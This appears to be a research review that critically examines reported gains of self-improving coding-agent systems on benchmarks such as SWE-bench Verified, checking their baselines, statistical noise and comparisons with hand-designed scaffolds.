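Agentless is a fixed procedure that proposes many edits and picks the best, which probably helped a model that was poor at working step by step. The simple mini-SWE-agent is weak with GPT-4o, but with Claude Opus 4.5 it comes close to the best result that the larger scaffolds reach. The last two rows are less clear than they look, because mini-SWE-agent used more money and time. With Claude Opus 4.8, it cost $1.92 and took over nine minutes per task, while Claude Code cost $0.67 and took just over two.

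Two companies report similar results from their own agents. Bloop's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps* describes an agent on Claude Sonnet 4 that did best after its developers removed their custom tools and left a shell and an editing tool. It scored about six points above mini-SWE-agent with the same model, so the editing tool may still have been worth adding in mid-2025. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* says the company's agent scored almost the same on Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it had only basic tools. Verdent's developers attribute this to the benchmark and say their users benefit from better tools. If they are right, an agent that is strong on SWE-bench can be weak in ordinary software work, so a claim that a starting agent is strong holds only for the benchmark that supports it.

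### Live-SWE-agent

*LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses mini-SWE-agent as the starting agent for a self-improving system. While it works on a task, the agent extends itself by writing scripts that serve as new tools. The system has no search phase.

Xia and colleagues did not change the loop, but they made two changes to the text that the model receives. In the opening prompt, they explained with examples how to create a tool and noted that it need not be useful beyond the current task. After each command's output, they added a message instructing the model to review its work and decide whether a new tool would help. The limits remain 250 steps and $3.

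The models wrote search tools, editors and some very specific programs, such as one that displays library catalogue records in readable form. The editors fix a weakness of the shell. The common command for replacing text, `sed`, reports success even if that text is not in the file, so the model may proceed as if it had fixed a bug when nothing has changed. One of the tools prints a warning in that case.

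| Model | mini-SWE-agent, unmodified | Live-SWE-agent | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 |

These gains are about 3 to 5 points, compared with 30 in the Darwin Gödel Machine's headline result, yet every final score in the table is higher than 50%. Newer models account for much of the difference in final scores. The gains are small because the starting agent already let the models do most of what they could.

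With 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores in this range is nearly three points, so none of the four gains is conclusive alone. Together they are better evidence, since all four are in the same direction. *SWE-ABS* strengthens the case by adding tests that reject subtly wrong solutions. On these stricter tests with Gemini 3 Pro, mini-SWE-agent dropped to 56.8% and Live-SWE-agent to 65.4%, which widened Live-SWE-agent's lead from 3.2 points to 8.6.

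A small sample can exaggerate a gain. In a smaller experiment on 50 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the unmodified agent solved 62%, the agent with only the new opening prompt 64%, and the full version 76%. The full version's 14-point gain is about three times the gain on the full benchmark. On the same 50 tasks, GPT-5 nano fell from 44% to 14% because it often misunderstood the purpose of the tools and got stuck in a loop.

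Whether this counts as self-improvement is debatable. The tools disappear when the task ends, and Xia and colleagues leave the problem of preserving them to future work. Only the text that the researchers added to the prompt carries over. The gain therefore measures how much a model benefits from being allowed and reminded to build tools, not whether the agent gets better from one task to the next.

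Xia and colleagues also compare their agent with three earlier self-improving systems on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their agent solved 65.0%, compared with 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% for SICA. The comparison leaves out unmodified mini-SWE-agent, so readers cannot tell how much of the 8.3-point lead comes from the new tools rather than the starting agent. On the full benchmark, unmodified mini-SWE-agent solved 59.8% with GPT-5 mini.

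### A test for any paper

To judge a reported gain, a reader can compare the final agent's score with the same model's score in a standard short scaffold on the same benchmark. The difference is what the run added beyond existing code. The researchers could have had the rest of the gain by starting with that code. Live-SWE-agent starts from the standard short scaffold, so its whole gain goes beyond existing code. For the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, the difference is only about 1 point when Anthropic's scaffold is the reference.

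If no such score exists, researchers can produce one cheaply. SWE-bench's team ran GPT-5 mini on all 500 tasks in about an hour and a half for $18. A new run should use the same tasks, model version and reasoning setting as the paper, since settings alone may explain much of the ten-point difference between the two DeepSeek V3.2 results.

A published figure should also be checked against results from other scaffolds. A reader who relied on the 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would conclude that the Darwin Gödel Machine started from a strong agent. Matching the short scaffold doesn't establish that a starting agent is strong, though falling below it can reveal a weak one. An agent that matches it may still have much room to improve, as GPT-4o's 15.6-point deficit to Agentless shows.

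## What happens when the search starts from a strong agent

A starting agent that already gets most of what it can out of its model leaves a self-improvement run little to find. Live-SWE-agent began with the short but strong mini-SWE-agent and gained 3 to 5 points, while the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 from a much weaker start. To compare such runs, one can divide each gain by the room the run had:

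normalised gain = (discovered score − starting score) / (ceiling − starting score).

Normalised gain divides the improvement in score by the headroom, so a value of 0.5 means that the run closed half the gap between its starting score and the ceiling. Nobody knows the model's best possible score, so the simplest substitute for the ceiling is 100%.

### How dividing by headroom changes the ranking

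The Darwin Gödel Machine rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified. With a ceiling of 100%, it had 80 points of headroom, so its normalised gain is 30/80, or 0.38. *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 76.4% to 87.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 55 tasks from the same benchmark, a normalised gain of 10.9/23.6, or 0.46. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore has the larger raw gain but the smaller normalised gain. The order reverses whenever the ratio of the two headrooms (here 3.4) exceeds the ratio of the two raw gains (2.8).

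Normalised gain, the improvement divided by the distance from the starting score to a ceiling, depends heavily on the ceiling chosen. Live-SWE-agent raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 70.6% to 75.4%. The normalised gain is 0.16 if the ceiling is 100%, but 0.89 if it is the 76.0% that the model reached in the larger SWE-agent scaffold.

Dividing by a small headroom also magnifies noise. The standard error of Live-SWE-agent's gain is about 3 points. Dividing that by 29.4 points of headroom gives an error of 0.10 in the normalised gain, but dividing it by 5.4 points gives an error of more than 0.5. For a very strong starting agent, the normalised gain is therefore almost useless unless the researchers tested on thousands of tasks.

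### Does the weakest model gain most?

Chen and colleagues' system uses Claude Opus 4.6 to read the logs of an agent's runs and edit its prompts, tools and control code. The system keeps an edit only if the agent still solves every task it solved before. Each search started from a scaffold the researchers had built from published prompts and tool definitions for the benchmark, so the starting agents were meant to be competent.

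They ran this search with three models on five benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation), WebShop (purchases on a simulated shopping site), GAIA (questions that require searching the web and reading files), τ³-Bench (customer-service conversations) and SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the starting and best scores in per cent, with the normalised gain for a ceiling of 100% in brackets.

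| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 53.0 → 97.0 (0.94) | 76.9 → 97.8 (0.90) | 83.6 → 94.8 (0.68) |
| WebShop | 36.0 → 49.0 (0.20) | 55.0 → 73.0 (0.40) | 60.0 → 76.0 (0.40) |
| GAIA | 20.3 → 37.4 (0.21) | 73.8 → 73.8 (0) | 73.8 → 83.5 (0.37) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.6 → 41.8 (0.24) | 45.5 → 63.6 (0.33) | 76.4 → 87.3 (0.46) |
| τ³-Bench | 93.5 → 94.6 (0.17) | 76.2 → 90.7 (0.61) | 89.6 → 95.0 (0.52) |

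The average raw gain is 14.5 points. Chen and colleagues report that the weakest model gains most, and suggest that weaker models have more bad habits that a scaffold can correct. In raw points, Qwen3.5-9B gains most on ALFWorld and GAIA and ties with GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench, but on WebShop it starts lowest and gains least.

The pattern is partly arithmetic, since an agent that starts at 83.6% cannot gain 44 points. As a share of the tasks each agent initially failed, Qwen3.5-9B's gain is the largest only on ALFWorld. On SWE-bench the order reverses completely: Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved six more of the 13 tasks it had failed, while Qwen3.5-9B solved ten more of 42.

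The normalised figures, in turn, are unfair to Qwen3.5-9B, because a small model probably can't reach 100% in any scaffold. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the model while they evolved its scaffold. Its best score rose from 37.4% to 41.7% on GAIA and from 49.0% to 54.0% on WebShop, which suggests that the model had become part of what limited the score. If so, its real headroom at the start was much smaller than the distance to 100%.

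All of these scores are generous because they are pass@2 figures, the search used the same tasks as the scoring, and the discovered score is from the best round. GPT-5.4 scored 63.6% on SWE-bench in the third round but 50.9% in the fifth, only 5.4 points above its starting score.

### GPT-5.4's low start on SWE-bench

GPT-5.4 solved 45.5% of the 55 SWE-bench tasks before the search. Chen and colleagues did not include a baseline with the same model in a standard scaffold on the same tasks, which would show whether this score is low. The next best guide is how related models scored. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini solved 59.8% of the full benchmark, GPT-5 solved 65.0% and GPT-5.5 solved 82.6%, each with one attempt per task. GPT-5.4 had two attempts and still scored about 14 points below GPT-5 mini.

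Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 76.4% of the 55 tasks in its own starting scaffold, and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved about 70% of the full benchmark in mini-SWE-agent with one attempt. Given these figures, the 55 tasks could be somewhat harder than the rest, but they are unlikely to be hard enough to explain why GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5 mini. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the standard error of a 45.5% score on 55 tasks is under 7 points.

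So the starting score was probably low for the model. If GPT-5.4 could solve 65% of these tasks in a short public scaffold, the evolved agent was still behind that scaffold at 63.6%, and none of the 18-point gain would go beyond existing code. The course of the run is consistent with this. Chen and colleagues explain that all three models peaked on SWE-bench by the second or third round because the failures came from only one or two types of component, much as they would if a single tool were broken. Running mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 on the 55 tasks would test this for a few dollars.

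### One method, two kinds of starting agent

A direct way to study the effect of the starting agent is to apply the same search method to a bare agent and to a working one. Two papers from 2026 come close to doing this with Self-Harness, a method in which a model edits its own scaffold without help from a stronger model.

*Self-Harness* (Hangfan Zhang, Shao Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the makers of the Darwin Gödel Machine) started from a deliberately minimal scaffold with a short prompt and basic tools for files and shell commands. In each round, the program groups the agent's failures by cause, the model proposes several small edits, and the program tests each one. The final agent beat the starting agent in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. Overall gains ranged from 3.5 points, for the model GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified, to 40.6 points, for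 the same model on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across several phone-style apps.

The gains also appear on the tasks labeled held out, where they range from 1.5 to 36.7 points. The model was never shown the logs of those tasks, but the program used their scores to reject every edit that lowered them, so they belong to the search set. Under that rule, the final score could hardly fall below the starting one, which makes nine improvements out of nine less impressive than it sounds. The smallest gain, from 48.5% to 50.0%, is one extra success in 66 attempts. The largest gains are much too big for selection to explain.

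On SWE-bench, the three models that started at 19.5%, 46.0% and 52.0% gained 22.0, 6.5 and 3.5 points. Those gains were 27%, 12% and 7% of the distance to 100%, so the models with higher starting scores improved less by both measures.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further*, then ran Self-Harness from three complete coding agents, OpenCode, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Pi. They also ran their own method, HarnessLens, and two others. Meta-Harness gives an outside agent the code, scores and logs of earlier candidates and lets it write new ones. HarnessFix traces failures to flaws in the scaffold and repairs them. Every run used a preview of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2.0, two sets of customer-service conversations (retail and banking) and a set of difficult database queries. Each search used 30 tasks, and the final scores came from 40 to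 72 other tasks that no method could use during the search.

With four benchmarks and three agents, each method has twelve chances to improve on an unmodified agent.

| Method | Below the starting agent | Equal | Above | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness | 5 | 4 | 3 | −1.6 |
| Meta-Harness | 7 | 2 | 3 | −1.3 |
| HarnessFix | 1 | 4 | 7 | +2.0 |
| HarnessLens | 0 | 5 | 7 | +4.3 |

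Self-Harness and Meta-Harness scored below the unmodified agent in 12 of their 24 combined pairs. The worst case was Self-Harness on OpenCode, which lowered the banking score from 20.9% to 10.45%.

The losses are weak evidence that the edits did harm. Each agent attempted each test task once, so the standard error of a single difference is roughly 6 to 9 points, and even the ten-point loss could be due to chance. If the edits had no effect and each change in score were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, 12 or more of the 18 pairs that changed would be losses about 12% of the time. It is safer to conclude that, in this set-up, the two methods did not improve agents that already worked.

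Xu and colleagues had reason to want rival methods to do badly, and one of their choices may have hurt Meta-Harness's results. Meta-Harness is designed for a stronger model to improve a weaker agent, but they used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in every role. The starting agents may not be at their best either, because Terminal-Bench runs stopped after 50 steps or ten minutes, and no edit could raise those limits.

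Two of the published scores are impossible given the number of test tasks. Codex's starting score on Terminal-Bench is 32.84%, which no whole number of successes on the 59 test tasks can produce. It equals 22 successes out of 67, the size of the banking test. The nearest possible scores are 32.2% and 33.9%, and either would leave the counts above unchanged. HarnessLens's score of 33.33% on banking with Pi is also impossible with 67 tasks.

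### Why edits to a good agent can make it worse

Xu and colleagues blame the way the older methods accept edits. These methods score an edit on all the tasks even when it affects only a few, so chance variation on the rest can hide its effect.

The rule in Self-Harness can accept useless edits by luck. In Xu and colleagues' version, the program splits the 30 tasks into groups of 20 and 10 and gives the agent two attempts at each task. It accepts an edit if neither group's score falls and at least one rises. If the agent succeeds in 35% of attempts, independently each time, and an edit has no effect on that rate, the new score will match or exceed the old one about 55% of the time on the larger group and 57% on the smaller. Multiplying these and subtracting the cases where both scores tie shows that about 30% of useless edits would pass.

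By the same calculation, an edit that lowers the agent's true success rate by five points would pass about one time in seven. Since the method can test up to 60 edits in a run, several harmful ones could accumulate. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which changes the exact numbers, but harmful edits could still pass.

When the starting agent is weak, this noise does little damage because some candidate edits bring large real gains that outweigh the mistakes. With a stronger starting agent, fewer candidates are real improvements, and luck accounts for more of the acceptances. The same method can therefore improve a bare agent and make a good one worse.

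HarnessLens tries to prevent this by choosing test tasks to suit each edit. It accepts an edit only if the logs show that the edit caused the improvement and a second batch of mostly new tasks confirms it. Otherwise it returns the agent unchanged, which accounts for its five ties. Xu and colleagues re-examined 19 comparisons from the runs on OpenCode. A rule based only on whether the score rose would have accepted ten edits, while theirs accepted five. One rejected edit had raised the score on its small batch by 50 points, but the logs did not show that it had fixed any task.

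On OpenCode, the simpler score-only rule gained 5 points on the retail tasks and nothing on the banking tasks or the database queries. The full method gained 10 points on retail, 4.5 on banking and 8.3 on the database queries. These are single runs on small test sets, but they are some evidence that a search can improve a working agent. The paper's headline figure of 7.6–13.6% is a relative improvement, while the averages for the three agents rise by 3.1 to 5.7 points.

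Even when the search starts from a strong agent, the improved agent may only match an existing one. HarnessLens raised OpenCode from 75% to 85% on the retail tasks, but unmodified Pi already scored 85%.

### Evolving Claude Code for research tasks

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, started from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model LongCat-2.0. Their tasks are long engineering problems in AI research, such as making a piece of software run faster. Each score, from 0 to 1, measures how far the agent moves a deliberately mediocre solution towards an expert's.

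Claude Opus 4.8 revised the scaffold over four rounds, based on the agent's work on three randomly chosen tasks from one family, System Optimization. It could change only the opening instructions, some standing rules and a few hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set moments. The revised scaffold tells the agent to work out what the scoring program rewards, to try a larger change when progress stalls, and to restore its best version before it finishes.

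Li and colleagues then froze the scaffold and tested it on tasks increasingly different from the original three. The average score rose by 0.12 on the original three tasks and by 0.06 on the other tasks in the family. The gain on the family was 0.03 with GPT-5.5 in place of LongCat-2.0. There was no clear gain on other families of tasks.

The relevant improvement for the same model is the 0.06 on unseen tasks. A short search can therefore improve a commercial agent a little, at least on work similar to the tasks it learned from. The improvement is half as large on the family's unseen tasks as on the search tasks, so the search-set scores in *HarnessX* may be considerably overstated.

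In the same paper, Li and colleagues also ran three other models in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in the scaffold made by each model's developer. For Kimi-K2.7-Code, moving from Claude Code to its developer's scaffold raised the average score by 0.055, and moving to OpenCode raised it by 0.046. Those differences are about as large as the 0.06 that LongCat-2.0 gained from evolving its scaffold, although they are averages over all 36 tasks and the 0.06 is for one family of tasks. To judge how much of that gain to credit to the search, one would want to know what LongCat-2.0 scores in OpenCode.

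### What a zero gain means

When a run starts from a strong agent and gains nothing, the loop may be too weak to find an improvement, or the agent may have no room left to improve. The reported gain is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, give a case in which the logs point to the loop. They ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on ALFWorld. The starting agent, which they called "stock", had a working loop but no instructions on strategy. Their method searched for better text for four parts of the instructions in turn, covering the agent's role, its strategy, the format of its actions and rules for checking itself. The agent solved 64.2% of 134 unseen tasks before the search and 65.7% after it, a difference of two tasks.

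That tie compares the starting agent with itself, because the search accepted no changes. The whole search had 64 trial runs, or 16 for each part. Comparing one proposed change with the current text on three tasks and checking it on about ten more takes 2 × 3 + 10 = 16 runs, so each part got only one try. The two extra tasks came from running the same agent again, since its results vary even with randomness in the model's output turned off.

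When Nguyen and colleagues used 32 runs to search over the self-checking rules alone, the agent reached 76.1%, a statistically significant gain of 11.9 points (p = 0.0046). The new rules were to stop repeating actions that had no effect and to open closed containers before taking things out. The starting agent therefore had room to improve, but how much is less certain, because a second search with 64 runs gained 8.2 points and one in a larger experiment gained 5.2, neither of them statistically significant.

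On WebShop, the same concentrated search accepted no change, and the score of 0.535 was not significantly different from the starting 0.518. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such rules have nothing to fix on this task. But Chen and colleagues gained 13 to 18 points on WebShop with three other models, in a search that could also change tools and control code. Both results can be right, because the models differed and Chen and colleagues scored more leniently. The narrow search found no useful text for one part of the instructions, which does not show that the agent had reached its model's limit.

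Chen and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.4 on GAIA is closer to the hard case of improving a strong agent, because the agent started at 73.8%. A search that maintained one scaffold for all 103 questions never beat that score and ended at 49.5%. A second search kept several scaffolds, sent each question to the one that had done best on similar questions, and reached 87.4%. The questions appear to have needed conflicting changes that no single scaffold could combine.

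The scoring rule also helped hide the decline, because an agent needed to pass only one of two attempts at a task. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task on each attempt meets that standard 99% of the time. If a bad edit cuts the chance to 60%, the agent still meets it 84% of the time, so the program will usually detect no regression and keep the edit.

Some of the recovered 13.6 points may come from the routing. The program chose scaffolds using earlier results on the same questions that it scored, while an unseen question would go to the scaffold with the best overall record. Still, a plain single-agent editor with the same routing reached 86.4%, so the room for improvement does not seem to depend on one particular editing method.

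Four kinds of data would help to tell a weak loop from an exhausted agent.

- **Another scaffold's score.** If the same model does clearly better in any other scaffold on the same tasks, there was something left to gain. If it does not, the question stays open, since all known scaffolds may share a weakness.
- **The record of the search.** Researchers can report how many edits the loop proposed, tested and accepted, and what the smallest useful step costs. A search that could afford one step per component says nothing about headroom.
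- **Results task by task.** For each task the agent fails, researchers can run it several more times and also run the same model in other scaffolds. A task that only another scaffold solves is evidence of headroom. One that the starting agent solves on a later try may only be luck, and one that the model never solves anywhere is probably beyond it.
- **A planted defect.** Researchers can damage the strong agent in a known way, for example by removing a tool worth ten points, and run the loop several times to see how often it makes the repair.

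The planted defect matters most, because it measures how often the loop finds an improvement that certainly exists. Suppose that, before the run, a reader thinks it equally likely that the agent has ten points of headroom or none, and that the loop finds such an improvement with probability r. After a zero gain, the probability that headroom remains is

(1 − r) / (2 − r).

If the loop repairs planted defects nine times in ten, the probability that there is still an improvement to find after the search finds none is 9%, and the zero is good evidence that little remains. If it repairs three in ten, the probability is still 41%, and the zero is almost no evidence. Repairing a known kind of damage is probably easier than inventing something new, so the true success rate r for new ideas will be lower and the zero weaker evidence than calculated here.

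The number of test tasks also limits this inference. In Nguyen and colleagues' successful search, 28 of the 134 tasks changed outcome, which gives the difference a standard error of about 4 points. With that much noise, a search that measured no gain could still have produced a real gain of up to 8 points, which is larger than most gains that searches have achieved starting from working agents.

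## Whether discovered agents beat hand-designed ones or only catch up

Whether a discovered agent is preferable to an existing one depends on the performance gap between them, which varies with the existing agent chosen for comparison. Papers on self-improving agents often call that agent the "state of the art", but they use the phrase in at least four senses. A discovered agent can match the state of the art in one sense and trail it by more than ten points in another.

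### Four meanings of "state of the art"

Researchers use the phrase for:

- the best open agent with a checked result, meaning that the benchmark's maintainers had access to the agent and reproduced what it submitted
- the best open agent, including agents whose developers are the only source for the score
- the best agent of any kind, including commercial products with private code
- a well-known representative agent, which researchers choose for its popularity and not its rank

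The top score can only rise or stay the same as the definition widens from checked open agents to all open agents, and then to all agents. A representative agent can rank anywhere.

None of these definitions requires both agents to use the same model, so an agent that loses to a leaderboard entry with a newer model may still have the better scaffold. The gap is also harder to interpret if researchers copy the reference agent's published score instead of rerunning the agent, because the published runs may have used different time limits or settings. Comparing the two agents on tasks that guided the search favours the discovered agent.

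### OpenHands as the reference for the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues compared their discovered agent with the best open SWE-bench entry that had a checked result on 16 April 2025. That entry was OpenHands with its CodeAct v2.1 scaffold, which ran the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). On the 200 tasks used in the search, the discovered agent scored 50.0% and OpenHands scored 51.0%. OpenHands's 53.0% is for all 500 tasks, so it isn't comparable. The 51.0% appears to come from scoring the published entry on the smaller set, not from a new run.

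The gap between the two scaffolds, which run the same model, is therefore −1 point, or two tasks. The standard error of such a difference is about 5 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 points behind to 9 ahead. Zhang and colleagues call the two agents "comparable", which is fair if the word allows for a gap anywhere in that range.

The choice of tasks probably favors the discovered agent slightly, because the run scored its best candidates on these 200 tasks and returned the one with the highest score, while OpenHands was a single fixed entry. The web framework Django supplies 153 of the 200 tasks, compared with 231 of the 500 in the whole benchmark, according to *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The other 47 come from Sphinx and Astropy, so the comparison with OpenHands doesn't cover projects such as SymPy, matplotlib or scikit-learn.

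Comparing only with checked entries is defensible, because an unchecked score is only the developers' own claim. It also happened to give a reference agent that used the same model as the search. But it left out open agents that scored higher with newer models. Augment Code's agent, from the same spring, reached 65.4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, and SWE-agent reached 58.2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone. The discovered agent reached 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about level with SWE-agent and 6 points behind Augment's agent, which also used o1.

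Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent falls short of the best closed ones, and they attribute the gap to elaborate work by teams of experts. The published run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, and they leave open whether a longer one would close the gap. They also say the agent is on par with openly available ones, which is true of checked entries that use the same model but not of the best open agent of the time.

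### Aider on Polyglot

Zhang and colleagues chose aider as the representative agent for comparison on Polyglot because many programmers use it, it supports several languages, and its developers test it on this benchmark. They report that the discovered agent scored below aider at the start and far above it at the end.

Zhang and colleagues also write that human developers had tuned aider against Polyglot for over a year. The benchmark dates from December 2024, about four months before they set their SWE-bench reference. Aider was older, but its developers had far less than a year to adapt it to Polyglot's 225 exercises.

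The scoring rule matters more, since it suits the discovered agent better than Aider. Zhang and colleagues scored both agents by pass@1 instead of the leaderboard's pass@2 because they consider pass@1 closer to real programming. The search selected agents for their success in a single submission, and the discovered agent could make up to three attempts of its own before submitting. Aider's published results include a second try with feedback, which pass@1 removes. An agent that leads under pass@1 can trail under pass@2, and Zhang and colleagues report only pass@1.

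The choice of model could also change the result, since switching from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) raised even the starting agent's score by more than the search did. Zhang and colleagues describe the scoring rule for the aider reference but do not name the model. If aider ran o3-mini, as the discovered agent did, then the discovered agent beat one popular tool with the same model, though under a different scoring rule from the one aider's developers report.

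### The Huxley-Gödel Machine and "human-level" agents

The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 tasks (56.7%) from SWE-bench Verified, against 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 for SICA. SICA's score comes from a shortened run, because the system hit repeated errors after using 45% of its computing budget. A two-task lead could easily be due to chance. The difference in computing time is larger. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that the new method needed 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours. All three agents came out of self-improvement runs, so these results don't show how any of them compares with hand-designed agents.

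The paper's title claims "human-level" development of coding agents, and the evidence comes from SWE-bench Lite, another selection of 300 tasks from the same family of benchmarks. One discovered agent scored higher than SWE-agent, the best hand-designed agent with a checked result, when both used GPT-5 mini with matched budgets. With GPT-5, a discovered agent matched the best checked results of hand-designed agents. The search had developed that agent on SWE-bench Verified using GPT-5 mini.

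The GPT-5 mini comparison is the better test of the scaffold because it holds the model and the budget fixed. In the GPT-5 comparison, the checked agents use whatever models their developers chose, so parity could reflect a better model in a worse scaffold, or the reverse. Its strength is that both the model and the benchmark differ from those used in the search, although SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified share some tasks. On 300 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two agents is about 4 points, so a lead would need to be about 8 points to be clear.

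The technology news site The Decoder also reports a score of 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini, which it says beat the best hand-designed agent using that model on the official leaderboard. That score is only 1.6 points above mini-SWE-agent's 59.8%, with a standard error of about 3 points on the difference, and the same benchmark guided the search. Live-SWE-agent has since reached 63.0% with the same model and no search phase.

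### A chain of comparisons between self-improving systems

Many papers compare their system mainly with earlier self-improving systems. This practice began with the Darwin Gödel Machine, two of whose controls imitate the earlier systems SICA and ADAS. The SICA control always builds on the best agent and reached 39.7% on SWE-bench. In the ADAS control, the starting agent writes every change, and it reached 39.0%. Both controls began with the same weak agent, so these results compare search methods and don't show whether any of the resulting agents is good.

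*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine by changing the evidence used for each edit. Earlier systems show the editing model one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it the same agent's work on two tasks, to reveal a recurring weakness, or two agents' work on the same task, so that one can learn from the other. The extra evidence comes from logs that the search already has.

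Liu and colleagues ran both systems with the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the same starting agent, and the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 edits.

| Tasks | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks used in the search | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60-task subset used in the search | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents evolved on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
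| SWE-bench Multilingual, agents evolved on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

This experiment is well designed for comparing two search methods. Both systems have the same model, starting point and budget, and neither search used the benchmarks in the last two rows. The 5-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is only three tasks, but the 15-point lead on Polyglot is less likely to be luck. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources allowed few independent runs, so the variation between searches is uncertain.

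The table has no hand-designed agent, though, and Liu and colleagues' outside comparison is between models. Their headline result is that a small open model in the discovered scaffold beats GPT-5 on Polyglot with about 117 times fewer parameters. They copied the closed models' scores from a website that collects aider's Polyglot results, and the parameter counts are outside estimates. The two sides differ in both model and scaffold, and aider's leaderboard allows two attempts. The result shows that a good scaffold can make up for a smaller model on these exercises, but not how Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would do in aider, OpenHands or mini-SWE-agent.

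One of their transfer experiments suggests that the missing comparison with a hand-designed agent matters. They ran the scaffolds from the SWE-bench search unchanged with a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The starting agent solved 45.0% of the 60 tasks and the discovered agent solved 75.0%. But the starting agent had solved 68.3% with a much smaller Qwen model, so it was apparently a poor fit for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An older DeepSeek model, V3.2, had solved 70.8% of the full benchmark with mini-SWE-agent, a short public scaffold. That scaffold might therefore have closed most of the 30-point gap, and a small additional run on the same 60 tasks would have tested this.

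It is tempting to link the published comparisons and conclude that the newest system must be well ahead of hand-designed agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the sum would be

(Mendel − Huxley) + (Huxley − Darwin) + (Darwin − OpenHands) = 5.0 + 3.3 − 1.0 = 7.3 points.

Adding the three differences is not meaningful, because they come from different models and partly from different tasks. A scaffold's lead on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may not carry over to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the model used in the OpenHands comparison. Even if it did, the sum would have a standard error of about 13 points, because the standard errors of the three differences are about 8, 9 and 5. So even after a series of small leads over earlier systems, the final agent may be no better than OpenHands was in April 2025, and hand-designed agents have improved since then. Each paper could avoid this problem by running one current hand-designed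 agent on its own model and tasks.

Other papers don't compare even their starting agent with an outside baseline. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) has a frozen model rewrite its scaffold for text-based games and measures the headline gains of 15 to 39 points against the initial scaffold. Zhou does cite a re-evaluation in which evolved scaffolds could fail to beat simpler uses of extra computation at test time.

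### Agentic Harness Engineering and Codex

Lin and colleagues do include hand-designed agents in their comparison, which uses Terminal-Bench 2. Their system, AHE, edits a scaffold's prompts, tools, control code and long-term memory. For each edit, it must predict which tasks the edit should fix and which it might break, and it keeps or drops the edit depending on the next round's results. GPT-5.4 solves the tasks, analyses the failures and writes the edits.

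| Agent, all with GPT-5.4 | Solved |
|---|---|
| OpenCode (hand-designed) | 47.2% |
| Terminus-2 (hand-designed) | 62.9% |
| Starting agent, one shell tool | 69.7% |
| Codex (hand-designed) | 71.9% |
| AHE after ten rounds | 77.0% |

AHE's lead over Codex is 5.1 points, about four or five tasks. Its leads over Terminus-2 and OpenCode are less impressive than they look, because the starting agent, a bare shell loop, was already ahead of them by 6.8 and 22.5 points. OpenCode is a complete agent, so to score that far below a shell loop it must either suit GPT-5.4 badly or have been poorly configured in this test.

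Lin and colleagues ran the search on all 89 tasks and report the best of its ten rounds on those same tasks. The 77.0% score therefore benefits from selection, unlike Codex's score in this experiment. If each agent had attempted each task once, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.5 points, which is larger than the lead over Codex.

It is also unclear whether Lin and colleagues reran the three hand-designed agents or copied their scores from earlier runs, because their account of the main experiment doesn't state this. They extended the time limit to an hour per task, so scores copied from runs with shorter limits would be too low. All nine of these agents' scores by difficulty level correspond to whole numbers of tasks, as they would with a single attempt per task. AHE's 77.0% corresponds to 68.5 tasks, which is an average over at least two attempts. The hand-designed agents'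 scores are therefore probably noisier. On the 30 hardest tasks, Codex solved 17 and AHE solved 16.

SWE-bench Verified is the best test of whether the improvement is general, because the search never used it. The evolved agent solved 75.6% of the tasks and the starting agent 75.2%, a difference of two tasks in 500, but the evolved agent used 12% fewer tokens, which benefits users. The SWE-bench comparison didn't include a hand-designed agent, so the evolved agent's lead over Codex was shown only on the tasks used in the search.

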